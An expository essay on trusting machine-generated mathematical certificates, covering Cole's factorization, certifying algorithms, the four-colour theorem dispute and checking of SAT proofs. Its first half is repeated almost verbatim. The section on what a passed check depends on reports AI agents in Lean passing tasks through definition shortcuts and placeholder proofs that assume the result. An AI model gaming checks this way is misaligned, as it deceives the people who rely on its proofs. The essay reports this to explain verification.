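# Trust in machine-generated mathematical certificates that their audience has not checked

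## What is a mathematical certificate, and what does it mean to check one?

A mathematical certificate is data that lets somebody confirm a claim without repeating the search that found it. It may be a pair of factors, a matrix, a log of logical steps or a proof written as computer code. The checker is the person or program that decides whether a certificate is valid. Computers now produce certificates far too long for anyone to read, and most people who believe the results have not checked them. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force drives the fluid. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) describes the proof as 166 pages of argument backed by 616,000 lines of machine-checked code, and knew of nobody who had read the whole argument.

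Other certificates fit on one line. The seventeenth-century scholar Marin Mersenne claimed that 2^67 − 1 is prime, and this multiplication refutes him:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 2^67 − 1

Anyone with a pencil and some patience can confirm the factorization of 2^67 − 1, but finding the factors was much harder. *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (Cole, 1903) reports that Cole first searched the first sixteen million whole numbers for a factor without success. He then looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, using what he knew about its remainders to narrow the candidates until one worked. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) says that Cole presented the result without a word, by working out both sides on the board, and later said the search had taken "three years of Sundays". A computer now finds the factors in a few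 seconds, according to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*, but checking them is still much easier than finding them.

Mathematicians knew that 2^67 − 1 is composite before Cole had the certificate. PrimePages' *193707721* records that Édouard Lucas showed this in 1876, by a method that produces no factors. Cole notes that Lucas's calculations also indicated that 2^89 − 1 is composite. That number is prime. A reader of Lucas therefore had one correct result and one wrong one, and could tell which was which only by redoing the calculations.

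A certificate also differs from a proof that explains why a result is true. Cole's factors prove that 2^67 − 1 is composite, but they don't explain why. Gamburd cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that understanding a theory takes more than knowing that no obstacle blocks the route to it. Gamburd adds that a certificate shows only that the route is clear.

Certificates are easiest to come by when the claim is that something exists, because the thing itself will do. A claim that nothing of some kind exists leaves nothing to exhibit. To call 2^61 − 1 prime is to say that it has no factors, and here Cole had a harder time as a reader: he found the published proof "hardly satisfactory" and verified the fact with a long computation of his own. (Number theorists have since devised short certificates for primality too, but it took new mathematics to get them.)

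*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which a yes and a no both have short certificates. The question is whether two colours are enough to colour a network of points joined by lines so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If the answer is yes, the colouring proves it. If the answer is no, the network contains a closed loop with an odd number of lines. This loop proves the answer because colours must alternate along it, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours. With three colours, a colouring still proves a yes, but mathematicians know of no comparably short certificate that works for every no.

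It can also be hard to certify that no solution is better than a given one. Suppose a manager wants to split colleagues into as many working pairs as possible, and only some pairs get along. A list of five workable pairs, with nobody in more than one, shows that five is possible. To show that six is impossible, the manager can name five people such that every workable pair includes at least one of them, since each pair uses up at least one of the five. But sometimes no such five people exist even though five pairs is the maximum, and then the certificate has to be more complicated. When nobody has found a short certificate, it may have to be a record of how a computer ruled out every possibility. SAT solvers, programs that search for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, produce step-by-step logs of this kind, which can be enormous.

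### What a passed check depends on

A passed check establishes the claim people care about only if four things hold together:

1. The statement is the one they meant to settle.
2. The encoding, which is the translation of the question into the form a solver or checker works on, is faithful.
3. The checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a certificate for a false claim.
4. Somebody really ran the check, on this file, to the end.

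All four conditions are present in Cole's multiplication, though they are easy to miss. Mersenne claimed that the number was prime, and two factors larger than 1 refute that. The string of 21 digits is the encoding, and anyone who miscopies it will be factoring a different number. A reader who trusts the product without checking it relies on someone else for the last condition.

Casting out nines, an old shortcut for testing a multiplication, is not a sound checker. It replaces each number by the sum of its digits, repeatedly, until one digit remains. Both of Cole's factors reduce to 1, and so does their product, so the multiplication passes. It would also pass if two digits of the product were swapped. Every correct multiplication passes this test, but so do some wrong ones, so a pass does not prove that the multiplication is correct.

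In bigger certificates, the statement being proved is often the weak point. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, lists this first among the things that can still go wrong after a complete check. If the definitions and theorem statements are wrong, he writes, "the proofs mean nothing". He worries less about established mathematics, which supplies its own definitions, than about computer security, where he has seen people set up their models in dubious ways that favour the result they want. AI systems have exploited the same weakness. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a group of AI agents working in Lean, a language in which theorems and proofs are code that a computer checks. Of 71 tasks, 34 passed because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. The shortcut changed the meaning of the statement, so even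 a perfect checker would have accepted it.

They also cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs for containing a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. The fourth condition fails here because Lean ran without an error but did not check the whole proof.

*Lean4Lean* (2024) lists three ways to guard against mistakes in a checker: test it, write a second checker independently, or prove mathematically that it is correct. Testing is the weakest of the three because it is best at catching frequent, minor faults, whereas soundness bugs are rare. Still, most proof assistants (the family of programs that includes Lean) have had some.

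### Small checkers for large programs

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a passed check to mean that the claim is true. It includes the checker, the hardware it runs on and the encoding of the problem. Certificates are useful because the trusted base does not include the program that found the certificate. That program may be huge, buggy or secret, and a sound checker will still reject any certificate the program produces for a false claim.

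McConnell and colleagues turned this into a principle for writing software. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user has to trust that y is right. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness w, their word for a certificate, and a separate checker accepts the triple (x, y, w) only if w proves that y is the correct output for x. If the checker rejects the triple, either y is wrong or only w is, and the user discards both. Mehlhorn and his colleague Stefan Näher came to the idea after finding a bug in the part of their software library that tests whether a network can be drawn on a page with no lines crossing. The checker catches wrong outputs whether they come from a coding error or a mistaken method. In his slides *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn points out that a company could keep its program secret and publish only the checker, which would still let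 users check the program's outputs.

McConnell and colleagues stress that the checker must be simple and that the user must also be able to understand easily why w proves that y is correct. The user of the two-colour program need not know that every network that fails the test contains an odd loop, but must see that an odd loop rules out two colours. A person who cannot follow that step still has to trust a program, but trusting a small program is better than trusting a large one because other people can examine it thoroughly.

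For formal proofs, the corresponding idea is the de Bruijn criterion, named after N. G. de Bruijn. In Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's definition, quoted by Paulson, a proof assistant satisfies the criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. The assistant stores each proof in full, as a chain of elementary logical steps. The file may be megabytes long, but the checker only has to verify that each step follows one of a small number of rules. Someone who distrusts the assistant completely can write a checker from scratch. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a course text, explains that a success message then means only that the checker has validated one explicit certificate against the original goal. The search that produced the certificate may have been inefficient or buggy.

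A proof checker should be small because someone has to check it too. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, argues that the last tool in the chain must be simple, because otherwise the checking of checkers would never end. Appel, Michael and colleagues, in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, built a minimal checker to find out how small the trusted base could be for theorems about the safety of machine code. They still had to trust the logic, the definition of "safe" and the checker.

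Some proof assistants don't store their proofs. Stored proofs take up a lot of memory, so in the 1970s Robin Milner designed a system, Edinburgh LCF, that carries out each step and then forgets it. Only a protected core of the program can create theorems, and it can do so only by applying the rules. Paulson, who defends the design, concedes that a sceptic has to trust the core, because there is no certificate to check elsewhere.

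### The dispute over the four-colour theorem

Mathematicians first argued seriously about these questions over the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour the regions of any map in the plane so that neighbouring regions differ. People also place unearned trust in ordinary proofs that they can read. Alfred Kempe published such a proof of the theorem in 1879, and it stood for 11 years before anyone showed it was wrong, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026).

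Kempe's strategy was sound despite his mistake. The idea is to assume that some maps need five colours, take the smallest such map, and derive a contradiction. This requires a list of configurations, which are small groups of neighbouring regions. Every smallest counterexample must contain at least one configuration on the list, yet none can contain any of them, because a four-colouring of a smaller map would extend to the whole map. Kempe's list was very short, and his argument failed for a region with five neighbours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken made the strategy work in 1976 with a list of 1,834 configurations (Cook, 2026, *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*), and a computer checked each one. Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* puts the machine time at more than 1,000 hours. Haken later said, in a lecture that Gamburd quotes, that the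 computer could have printed the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made the best-known objection in 1979. In Secco and Pereira's reconstruction (*Proofs Versus Experiments*, 2017), traditional proofs convince people, can be translated into formal logic, and are surveyable, which means that a mathematician can go through them. The four-colour proof meets the first two conditions, but no one could verify its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians believe the calculations are correct because they believe the machine worked, and that belief rests on evidence about machines. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was the first that people knew by something like experiment, and that the concept of proof would have to change.

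Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the verification of a proof. In his view, a good mathematician's complicated argument does not become a different sort of argument because I cannot follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted the empirical element but denied that it was new, since people who calculate by hand also rely on the calculation having gone well. Edward Swart held that all mathematical truths are a priori however people reach them, though according to the MAA's summary of his article, he also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. In 2008, Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know a computer-proved theorem only partly by deduction, but he saw no loss of certainty in this, because a computer's report that it has found a proof may deserve more trust than a human being's.

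Teller and Prawitz seem to me compatible, and together they describe certificates well.

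## What is a mathematical certificate, and what does it mean to check one?

A mathematical certificate is data that accompanies a claim and lets someone confirm the claim without repeating the search that found it. It may be a pair of factors, a matrix, a log of logical steps or a proof written as computer code. The checker is the person or program that decides whether a certificate is valid. Computers now produce certificates far too long for anyone to read, and most people who believe the results have checked nothing themselves. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force drives the fluid. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) describes 166 pages of argument backed by 616,000 lines of machine-checked code. Gamburd knew of no public report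 that anyone had read the argument in full.

Other certificates fit on one line. The seventeenth-century scholar Marin Mersenne claimed that 2^67 − 1 is prime, and this multiplication refutes him:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 2^67 − 1

Anyone with some patience can confirm the factorization by multiplying the factors by hand. Finding them was much harder. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, reports searching the first sixteen million whole numbers for a factor without success. He then tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, using what he knew about its remainders to narrow the candidates until one worked. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) says that Cole presented the result silently, working out both sides on the board, and later said the search had taken "three years of Sundays". A computer now finds the factors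 in a few seconds, according to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*, but checking them is still much easier than finding them.

Mathematicians knew that 2^67 − 1 was composite before Cole had the certificate. Édouard Lucas showed this in 1876 by a method that produces no factors, as PrimePages' *193707721* records. Cole notes that Lucas's calculations also suggested that 2^89 − 1 was composite, but it is prime. A reader of Lucas therefore had one right result and one wrong one, and could not tell which was which without redoing the calculations.

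A certificate also differs from a proof that explains. Cole's factors prove that 2^67 − 1 is composite, but they don't explain why. Gamburd borrows an image from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that understanding a theory takes more than knowing that no obstacle blocks the route to it. Gamburd adds that a certificate shows only that the route is clear.

Certificates are easiest to come by when the claim is that something exists, because the thing itself will do. A claim that nothing of some kind exists leaves nothing to exhibit. To call 2^61 − 1 prime is to say that it has no smaller factors except 1, and here Cole had a harder time as a reader: he found the published proof "hardly satisfactory" and verified the fact with a computation of his own. (Number theorists have since devised short certificates for primality too, but it took new mathematics to get them.)

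*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives a case where both kinds of claim have short certificates. The problem is to decide whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If the answer is yes, the colouring proves it. If the answer is no, the network contains a closed loop with an odd number of lines. The loop proves the answer because colours must alternate along it, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours. With three colours, a colouring still proves a yes, but mathematicians know of no comparably short certificate that works for every no.

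Claims that nothing does better than a given solution raise the same difficulty. Suppose a manager wants to split colleagues into as many working pairs as possible, and only some pairs get along. A list of five such pairs shows that five is possible. To show that six is impossible, the manager can name five people such that every workable pair includes at least one of them, since each pair uses up at least one of the five. But sometimes no such five people exist even though five pairs is the maximum, and then the certificate has to be more complicated. Where nobody has found a clever certificate, it may have to be a record of how a computer ruled out every possibility. SAT solvers, programs that search for an assignment of true and false satisfying a logical formula, produce such records as step-by-step logs, which can be enormous.

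### What a passed check depends on

A passed check establishes the claim people care about only if four things hold together:

1. The statement is the one they meant to settle.
2. The encoding, which is the translation of the question into the form a solver or checker works on, is faithful.
3. The checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a certificate for a false claim.
4. Somebody really ran the check, on this file, to the end.

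All four conditions are present in Cole's multiplication, though they are easy to miss. Mersenne claimed that the number was prime, and two factors larger than 1 refute that claim. The 21-digit string encodes the number, so anyone who miscopies it will be factoring a different number. A reader who accepts the product without checking it relies on someone else for the last condition.

Casting out nines, an old shortcut for testing a multiplication, is a checker that is not sound. It replaces each number with the sum of its digits, repeatedly, until one digit remains. Both of Cole's factors reduce to 1, and so does their product, so the multiplication passes. It would also pass if two digits of the product were swapped. The test accepts every correct multiplication, but it also accepts some wrong ones, so a pass does not by itself prove that the multiplication is correct.

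With bigger certificates, the weak point is often the statement being proved. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, ranks this as the most important thing that can still go wrong after a complete check, because if the definitions and theorem statements are wrong, "the proofs mean nothing". He worries less about established mathematics, which supplies its own definitions, than about computer security, where he has seen people set up dubious models that favour the result they want. AI systems can exploit the same weakness. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a group of AI agents working in Lean, a language in which theorems and proofs are code that a computer checks. Of 71 tasks, 34 passed because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. The shortcut changed the meaning of the statement, so even a perfect checker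 would have accepted the result.

They also cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs for relying on a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. These 19 proofs failed the fourth condition because the software had run but had not checked the whole proof.

*Lean4Lean* (2024) lists three ways to guard against mistakes in a checker: testing it, writing a second checker independently, and proving mathematically that it is correct. Testing helps least with soundness, because it is best at catching frequent faults that do little harm, and soundness bugs are rare. Even so, most proof assistants (programs such as Lean) have had some.

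### Small checkers for large programs

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a passed check to mean that the claim is true. It includes the checker, the hardware it runs on and the encoding of the problem. Certificates are useful because the trusted base does not include the program that found them. That program may be huge, full of bugs or secret, and a sound checker will still reject any certificate it produces for a false claim.

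McConnell and colleagues turned this into a principle for writing software. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user has to trust that y is right. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness w, another word for a certificate, and a separate checker accepts the triple (x, y, w) only if w proves that y is the correct output for x. If the checker rejects the triple, y may still be correct and only w wrong, but the user trusts neither. Mehlhorn and his colleague Stefan Näher adopted the principle after finding a bug in their own software library, in the test for whether a network can be drawn on a page with no lines crossing. The checker catches wrong outputs whether they come from a coding error or a mistaken method. Mehlhorn points out in his slides, *Certifying Algorithms*, that one could even keep the program secret and publish only the checker.

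McConnell and colleagues stress that a simple checker is not enough. It must also be easy for the user to understand why w proves that y is correct. The user of the two-colour program need not know that every network that fails the test contains an odd loop, but must see that an odd loop rules out two colours. A person who cannot follow that step still has to trust a program, but a small one instead of a large one. This is a real gain, because other people can examine a small program thoroughly.

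The corresponding idea for formal proofs is the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. In the definition by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that Paulson quotes, a proof assistant satisfies the criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. The assistant stores each proof in full, as a chain of elementary logical steps. Although the file may run to megabytes, the checker only has to check that every step obeys one of a small number of rules, and a person who completely distrusts the assistant can write a new checker. Peano Lab's course text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that success then means only that a small checker has validated one explicit certificate against the original goal, however clumsy or buggy the search that produced it.

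A checker should be small because someone has to check it too. Barendregt (2007) argues in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* that the last tool in the chain must be simple, or there would always be another checker to check. Appel, Michael and colleagues built a minimal checker for proofs about the safety of machine code, described in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*. Its trusted base consists of the logic, the definition of "safe" and the checker itself.

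Some proof assistants do not store proofs. Stored proofs take up a lot of memory, so in the 1970s Robin Milner designed Edinburgh LCF, which carries out each step of a proof and then discards it. Only a protected core of the program can create theorems, and it can do so only by applying the rules of inference. Paulson, who defends the design, concedes that a sceptic has to trust the core, because there is no certificate to check elsewhere.

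### The dispute over the four-colour theorem

Mathematicians first argued seriously about these questions over the four-colour theorem, which states that any map in the plane can be coloured with at most four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and it stood for 11 years before anyone showed it was wrong, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). The proof was short enough for anyone in the field to read, but that did little to protect against the error.

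Kempe's strategy could still work despite his mistake. The strategy is to assume that some maps need five colours, take the smallest such map, and list configurations (small groups of neighbouring regions) with two properties. Every smallest counterexample must contain at least one configuration on the list, but no smallest counterexample can contain any of them, because a colouring of a smaller map would yield a colouring of the whole. These properties contradict each other, so no counterexample exists. Kempe's list was very short, and his argument failed for a region with five neighbours because he overlooked that swapping two colours in one chain of regions can disturb another chain. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken made the strategy work in 1976. Their list had 1,834 configurations (Cook, 2026, *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*), and a computer checked each one. Scientific American's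 *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* puts the machine time at more than 1,000 hours. In a lecture that Gamburd quotes, Haken later said that the computer could have printed the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made the best-known objection in 1979. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct it as follows. Traditional proofs convince people, can be translated into formal logic, and are surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through them. The four-colour proof convinces people and can be formalised, but no one could verify its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians believe the calculations are correct because they believe the machine worked, and that belief rests on evidence about machines. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was the first known by something like experiment,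 and that the concept of proof would have to change.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with its verification, since an expert's complicated argument does not become a different sort of argument when a reader fails to follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that there was an empirical element but denied that it was new, since people who calculate by hand also rely on the calculation being correct. Edward Swart held that all mathematical truths are a priori however people reach them, though according to the MAA's summary of his article, he also introduced a category between conjecture and theorem. In 2008, Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that knowledge of such a theorem is not purely deductive, but he did not think this made it unreliable, since a computer's report that it has found a proof may deserve more trust than a person's.

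Teller's and Prawitz's views are compatible, and together they are probably right. A certificate's validity doesn't depend on whether anyone reads it, but a person's grounds for thinking it valid are still evidence about how the checking went.

Some of the evidence in Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the Four Colour Theorem was poor, in the part done by hand as well as the part done by computer. Appel recalled an early audience in which people over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty could not believe 700 pages of hand calculation. The younger group had reason to doubt the hand calculation. Gonthier, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, notes that it covered some 10,000 cases and that readers found several small errors in it. In the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found another error, which Appel and Haken judged harmless to the result.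 John McCarthy (1986), in a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer*, thought the solution was to use the computer more. He proposed a single run of one program, together with a machine-checkable proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs yes.

Georges Gonthier came close to that in 2005. Starting from a streamlined 1990s proof with 633 configurations, he wrote both the mathematics and the computation in the proof assistant Coq, which checked everything. Zach (2005), in *Four Color Theorem Verified in Coq*, immediately connected the news to Tymoczko's paper. Gonthier's script runs to about 60,000 lines, but to confirm that it proves the four-colour theorem, a reader needs only the 200 or so that define maps, regions and the real numbers. Those lines need careful reading because small changes to them can make the theorem false. For instance, four colours are no longer enough if regions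 don't have to be in one piece. The checked proof also includes the step from regions in the plane to a finite combinatorial problem, which most papers on the subject make informally, so readers no longer have to take that encoding on trust.

Gonthier's Coq proof of the four colour theorem relies on a processor, an operating system, a compiler and Coq itself, none of which has been formally verified. Gonthier defends this reliance on the grounds that none of them is specific to this theorem and that people constantly test them on other jobs. The proof is still not surveyable in Tymoczko's sense, and belief in the theorem still rests partly on evidence about machines. But that evidence is much better than it was in 1976, when the proof depended on custom programs and a long case analysis by hand. The formal proof also does not explain why the theorem is true. Cook writes that everyone is satisfied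 that the theorem is true, yet no proof lets a reader see why, and mathematicians were still publishing new proofs in 2026.

### Three audiences

People who believe the four-colour theorem without having checked it differ in how much of it they could check. A lay reader can understand the claim about maps and could multiply Cole's factors, but cannot judge Gonthier's definitions or Coq. A mathematician from another field, such as a number theorist, could read the 200 or so lines of definitions, which use standard undergraduate material, and confirm that the statement is the right one, but would still depend on others for the soundness of the checker. Both count as non-experts here because neither can check the whole result. A specialist in formal proof could examine every part of the trusted base and rerun the script, but one who has not done so has no more first-hand evidence than the lay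 reader that anyone ran the file.

Experts openly accept results that a human cannot check. The computer scientist Richard Lipton heard Haken lecture at Yale soon after the proof of the four color theorem appeared. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, calls the proof a great achievement and says that a human cannot check it.

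## What does checking a SAT proof involve?

A SAT proof is the log that a SAT solver writes when it finds that a formula has no solution. Anyone can check a single step with pencil and paper, but the longest logs have so many steps that they would take many lifetimes to read. Someone also has to make sure that the formula expresses the theorem.

### Clauses and unit propagation

A SAT solver works on a formula made of clauses. Each clause lists alternatives, such as (a or not b), and holds if at least one of them is true. The formula holds only if all its clauses do.

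For example, suppose six points have a line between every pair. Can each line be coloured red or blue without making a triangle whose sides are all the same colour? The formula has one variable for each of the 15 lines, which is true if the line is red and false if it is blue. Each of the 20 triangles needs two clauses, so there are 40 clauses in total. If a triangle's sides are x, y and z, then (x or y or z) rules out an all-blue triangle and (not x or not y or not z) rules out an all-red one.

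If every pair of six points is joined by a red or blue line, there must be a triangle of a single colour, and this has a short human proof. Each point has five lines, so at least three of them share a colour, say red. If a red line joins any two of the points at the other ends of those three lines, it completes a red triangle. Otherwise, those three points form a blue triangle. (With five points, such a triangle can be avoided by colouring the sides of a pentagon red and its diagonals blue.) A SAT solver doesn't produce an explanation like this. It tries out values and works out their consequences, mainly by unit propagation.

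Unit propagation fills in values that the clauses force. If x and y are both true, then the clause (not x or not y or not z) has only one alternative left, so z must be false. That may leave another clause with only one alternative, which forces another value. The process stops when no more values are forced, or when some clause has no alternatives left, which is a contradiction. A clause with a single alternative is called a unit clause, which gives the process its name.

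### A refutation by hand

No values of a and b satisfy all four of these clauses:

1. (a or b)
2. (a or not b)
3. (not a or b)
4. (not a or not b)

Unit propagation can't start here, because every clause has two alternatives. A refutation has to add a clause first, and two additions are enough.

The first new clause is a. To check it, we assume a is false. Then b must be true to satisfy clause 1, but that makes clause 2 false. So a must be true, and we add it to the list as clause 5.

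The second is the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can never hold. Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 then makes b true, and this leaves clause 4 with no alternatives. This time the contradiction needed no assumption, so the original four clauses cannot all hold.

The log of this refutation contains only the two new clauses. For each one, the checker assumes that the clause is false and runs unit propagation until it reaches a contradiction. This test is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP. When a solver's guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver adds a clause that rules out the bad combination. These clauses normally pass the test, so the solver can write its log as it goes.

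### DRAT and LRAT

The standard log format, DRAT, extends RUP in two ways. It lets the solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which speeds up checking. Deletion is safe because removing a requirement can never make a formula harder to satisfy. DRAT also allows some new clauses that do not follow from the old ones. If a formula consists only of (a or b), then a does not follow, since b could be true and a false. But adding a is harmless, because any solution remains a solution when a is changed to true.

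The general rule applies to a new clause C that contains some alternative x. For every existing clause D that contains "not x", the checker combines C with the rest of D and applies the RUP test to the result. Heule, Kullmann and Marek, in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, leave as an exercise the proof that adding C is safe if every combination passes. Suppose that some assignment satisfies all the old clauses but not C. Changing x to true makes C true, and only clauses that contain "not x" could become false. For each such clause D, the combination of C and the rest of D was true before the change. Everything in C was false, so something in the rest of D was true, and D still holds after the change.

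Solvers need this freedom to exploit symmetry. In the six-point question, swapping red and blue turns any solution into another, so a solver can assume that one line is red and halve its work. That assumption does not follow from the 40 clauses, but the solver can justify it in a DRAT log by adding variables that express the swap.

A DRAT log does not tell the checker which old clauses lead to the contradiction. The checker has to find them, and a single line may require it to propagate thousands of unit clauses, according to Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*. Fast checkers rely on elaborate data structures to do this, which makes them hard to prove correct. The LRAT format removes the search by numbering the clauses and listing the ones to use. In LRAT, the refutation above contains this information:

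| New clause | Clauses to use, in order |
|---|---|
| 5: a | 1, 2 |
| 6: empty clause | 5, 3, 4 |

The checker looks up each clause on the list and crosses out the alternatives that are already false. If one alternative remains, it must be true. If none remains, the step is valid, and if two or more remain, the checker rejects the log. This procedure is simple enough that Cruz-Filipe and colleagues could build two checkers and prove them sound, one in the theorem prover Coq and the other in the theorem prover ACL2.

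An ordinary, unverified program called drat-trim adds the hints. It reads the solver's DRAT log, finds the clauses the proof needs and writes an LRAT log. Nobody has to trust drat-trim, because the verified checker checks its output. Of 225 LRAT logs for benchmark problems, the ACL2 checker accepted 212, rejected 11 as invalid, ran out of memory on one and crashed on another. The researchers examined the smallest rejected logs by hand and confirmed that they were invalid. The formulas for the rejected logs may still have no solution.

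A checker can have bugs even when its method has been proved sound. With a checker developed in Coq, for example, software translates the verified method into an ordinary programming language, programmers add code to read the files, and a compiler turns the result into machine code. Any of these steps could introduce a bug. The developers of a newer checker, cake_lpr, extended the guarantee to the machine code. They wrote the checker in CakeML, a language whose compiler has been proved correct, and proved that if the finished program reports success, the file it read contains a formula with no solution. The program may run out of memory, but then it does not report success. Users still have to trust the mathematical description of the processor and operating system, and the proof assistant that checked the proof. On a set of competition problems, cake_lpr took only about 1.2 times as long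 as the ACL2 checker on average.

### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two parts so that neither contains such a triple. In 2016 Heule and colleagues proved that this is impossible. The numbers from 1 to 7824 can be split this way, but adding 7825 makes it impossible.

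The encoding resembles the one for six points. Each number has a variable that is true if the number goes into the first part. Each triple has two clauses, one to stop it from lying entirely in the first part and one to stop it from lying entirely in the second. There are 9,472 triples up to 7825, so the formula has 18,944 clauses. The researchers then simplified it. If a number belonged to only one triple, they could remove that triple, because the number can be placed after all the others, in whichever part keeps the triple split. Doing this repeatedly removed 2,136 triples. They also put 2520, the number that occurs most often, in the first part, since swapping the two parts does not affect whether a division is valid.

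The formula was still too hard to solve in one piece, so they split it into a million subproblems, each fixing the positions of 12 to 49 numbers. The complete proof has to justify the simplifications, refute every subproblem, and show that the subproblems cover all possibilities. The computation ran on 800 processor cores for about two days and took roughly 35,000 CPU hours (one CPU hour is one core working for an hour). Checking the logs with drat-trim took another 16,000 CPU hours.

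The logs came to almost 200 terabytes, and even the best compression left 14 terabytes, which was too much to share. The researchers published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they split the problem into cases but contains none of the refutations. Anyone who wants to check the result has to run a solver on those cases for about 13,000 CPU hours to recreate the logs, and then check them. On a 16-core machine of similar speed, recreating and checking the logs would take about two and a half months.

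Checking the other half of the theorem takes about a second. Someone who has the division of the numbers up to 7824 only has to confirm that each of the 9,465 triples in that range has members in both parts. A beginner could write the program, and a patient person could do it on paper. Almost anyone can therefore check the result for 7824, but nearly everyone has to rely on people with access to a large computer for the result for 7825.

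The division fails at 7825 because of four smaller numbers. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7824 with 2520 in the first part, 5180 and 5865 are also in the first part, while 625 and 7800 are in the second. Since 5180² + 5865² = 7825², the number 7825 can't go in the first part, and since 625² + 7800² = 7825², it can't go in the second either. A reader can confirm both equations with a pocket calculator, but that doesn't check the theorem, because the claim that those four numbers are always in those parts rests on the same kind of computation as before.

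The first check relied on drat-trim, which nobody had proved correct. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, using a checker that its developers had proved sound in Coq. The paper reports that the regenerated logs took up 175 terabytes, or 389 terabytes with hints, in a format that preceded LRAT. Checking them took 2,608 CPU days, about four times as long as the original check and longer than solving the problem. This checker could not handle the simplifications, which need DRAT's looser rule. The two LRAT checkers later verified that part too, the faster one in less than nine seconds.

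### From the formula to the theorem

None of these checks shows that the clauses correctly encode the problem about Pythagorean triples. A 19-line C program generated the clauses, and Heule and colleagues suggested that people could check such a short program by reading it.

Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, in *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, listed the steps in the original proof that still rested on informal argument or on trust in a program: the link between the problem and the formula, the C program, the argument for splitting the problem into cases, and the handling of files too large for anyone to inspect. They did not claim that any of these steps was wrong, and thought a serious mistake unlikely, but a fully formal proof had to include them.

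They therefore stated the problem in Coq, wrote a Coq function that generates the formula, and proved that if the formula has no solution, no division of the positive whole numbers works. They also proved that the simplifications and the splitting into cases are valid. Their function produced the same formula as the C program, apart from the labels on the variables and clauses. The development takes 1,946 lines, tiny compared with the logs.

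The researchers proved in Coq that the theorem follows if all 1,000,001 formulas (the million subproblems and one more to show that they cover everything) have no solution, and they used a verified checker to confirm each formula separately. But the formal proof doesn't establish that they ran the checker on every file, because doing the whole job inside Coq would have taken too much time and memory. Readers have to trust the researchers' account of those runs.

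A person also has to judge whether the Coq statement matches the problem. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) lists the correctness of the encoding among the things people must accept before they accept a SAT proof of a conjecture, and describes it as impossible to guarantee formally. I think that is right in that no program can compare a formal statement with what people had in mind. But formalisation leaves the reader much less to compare, as it did with Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem. Here the reader mainly has to check a definition stating that whenever a² + b² = c², the three numbers do not all have the same colour.

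### Schur number five

The next famous SAT proof, about ten times larger, concerned a problem that Issai Schur studied in the early twentieth century. He considered colourings of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in which no two numbers of the same colour (possibly equal) add up to another number of that colour. Two colours are enough for the numbers up to 4 but not up to 5, which can be shown by unit propagation alone. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, so 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 can be neither colour, since 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 5.

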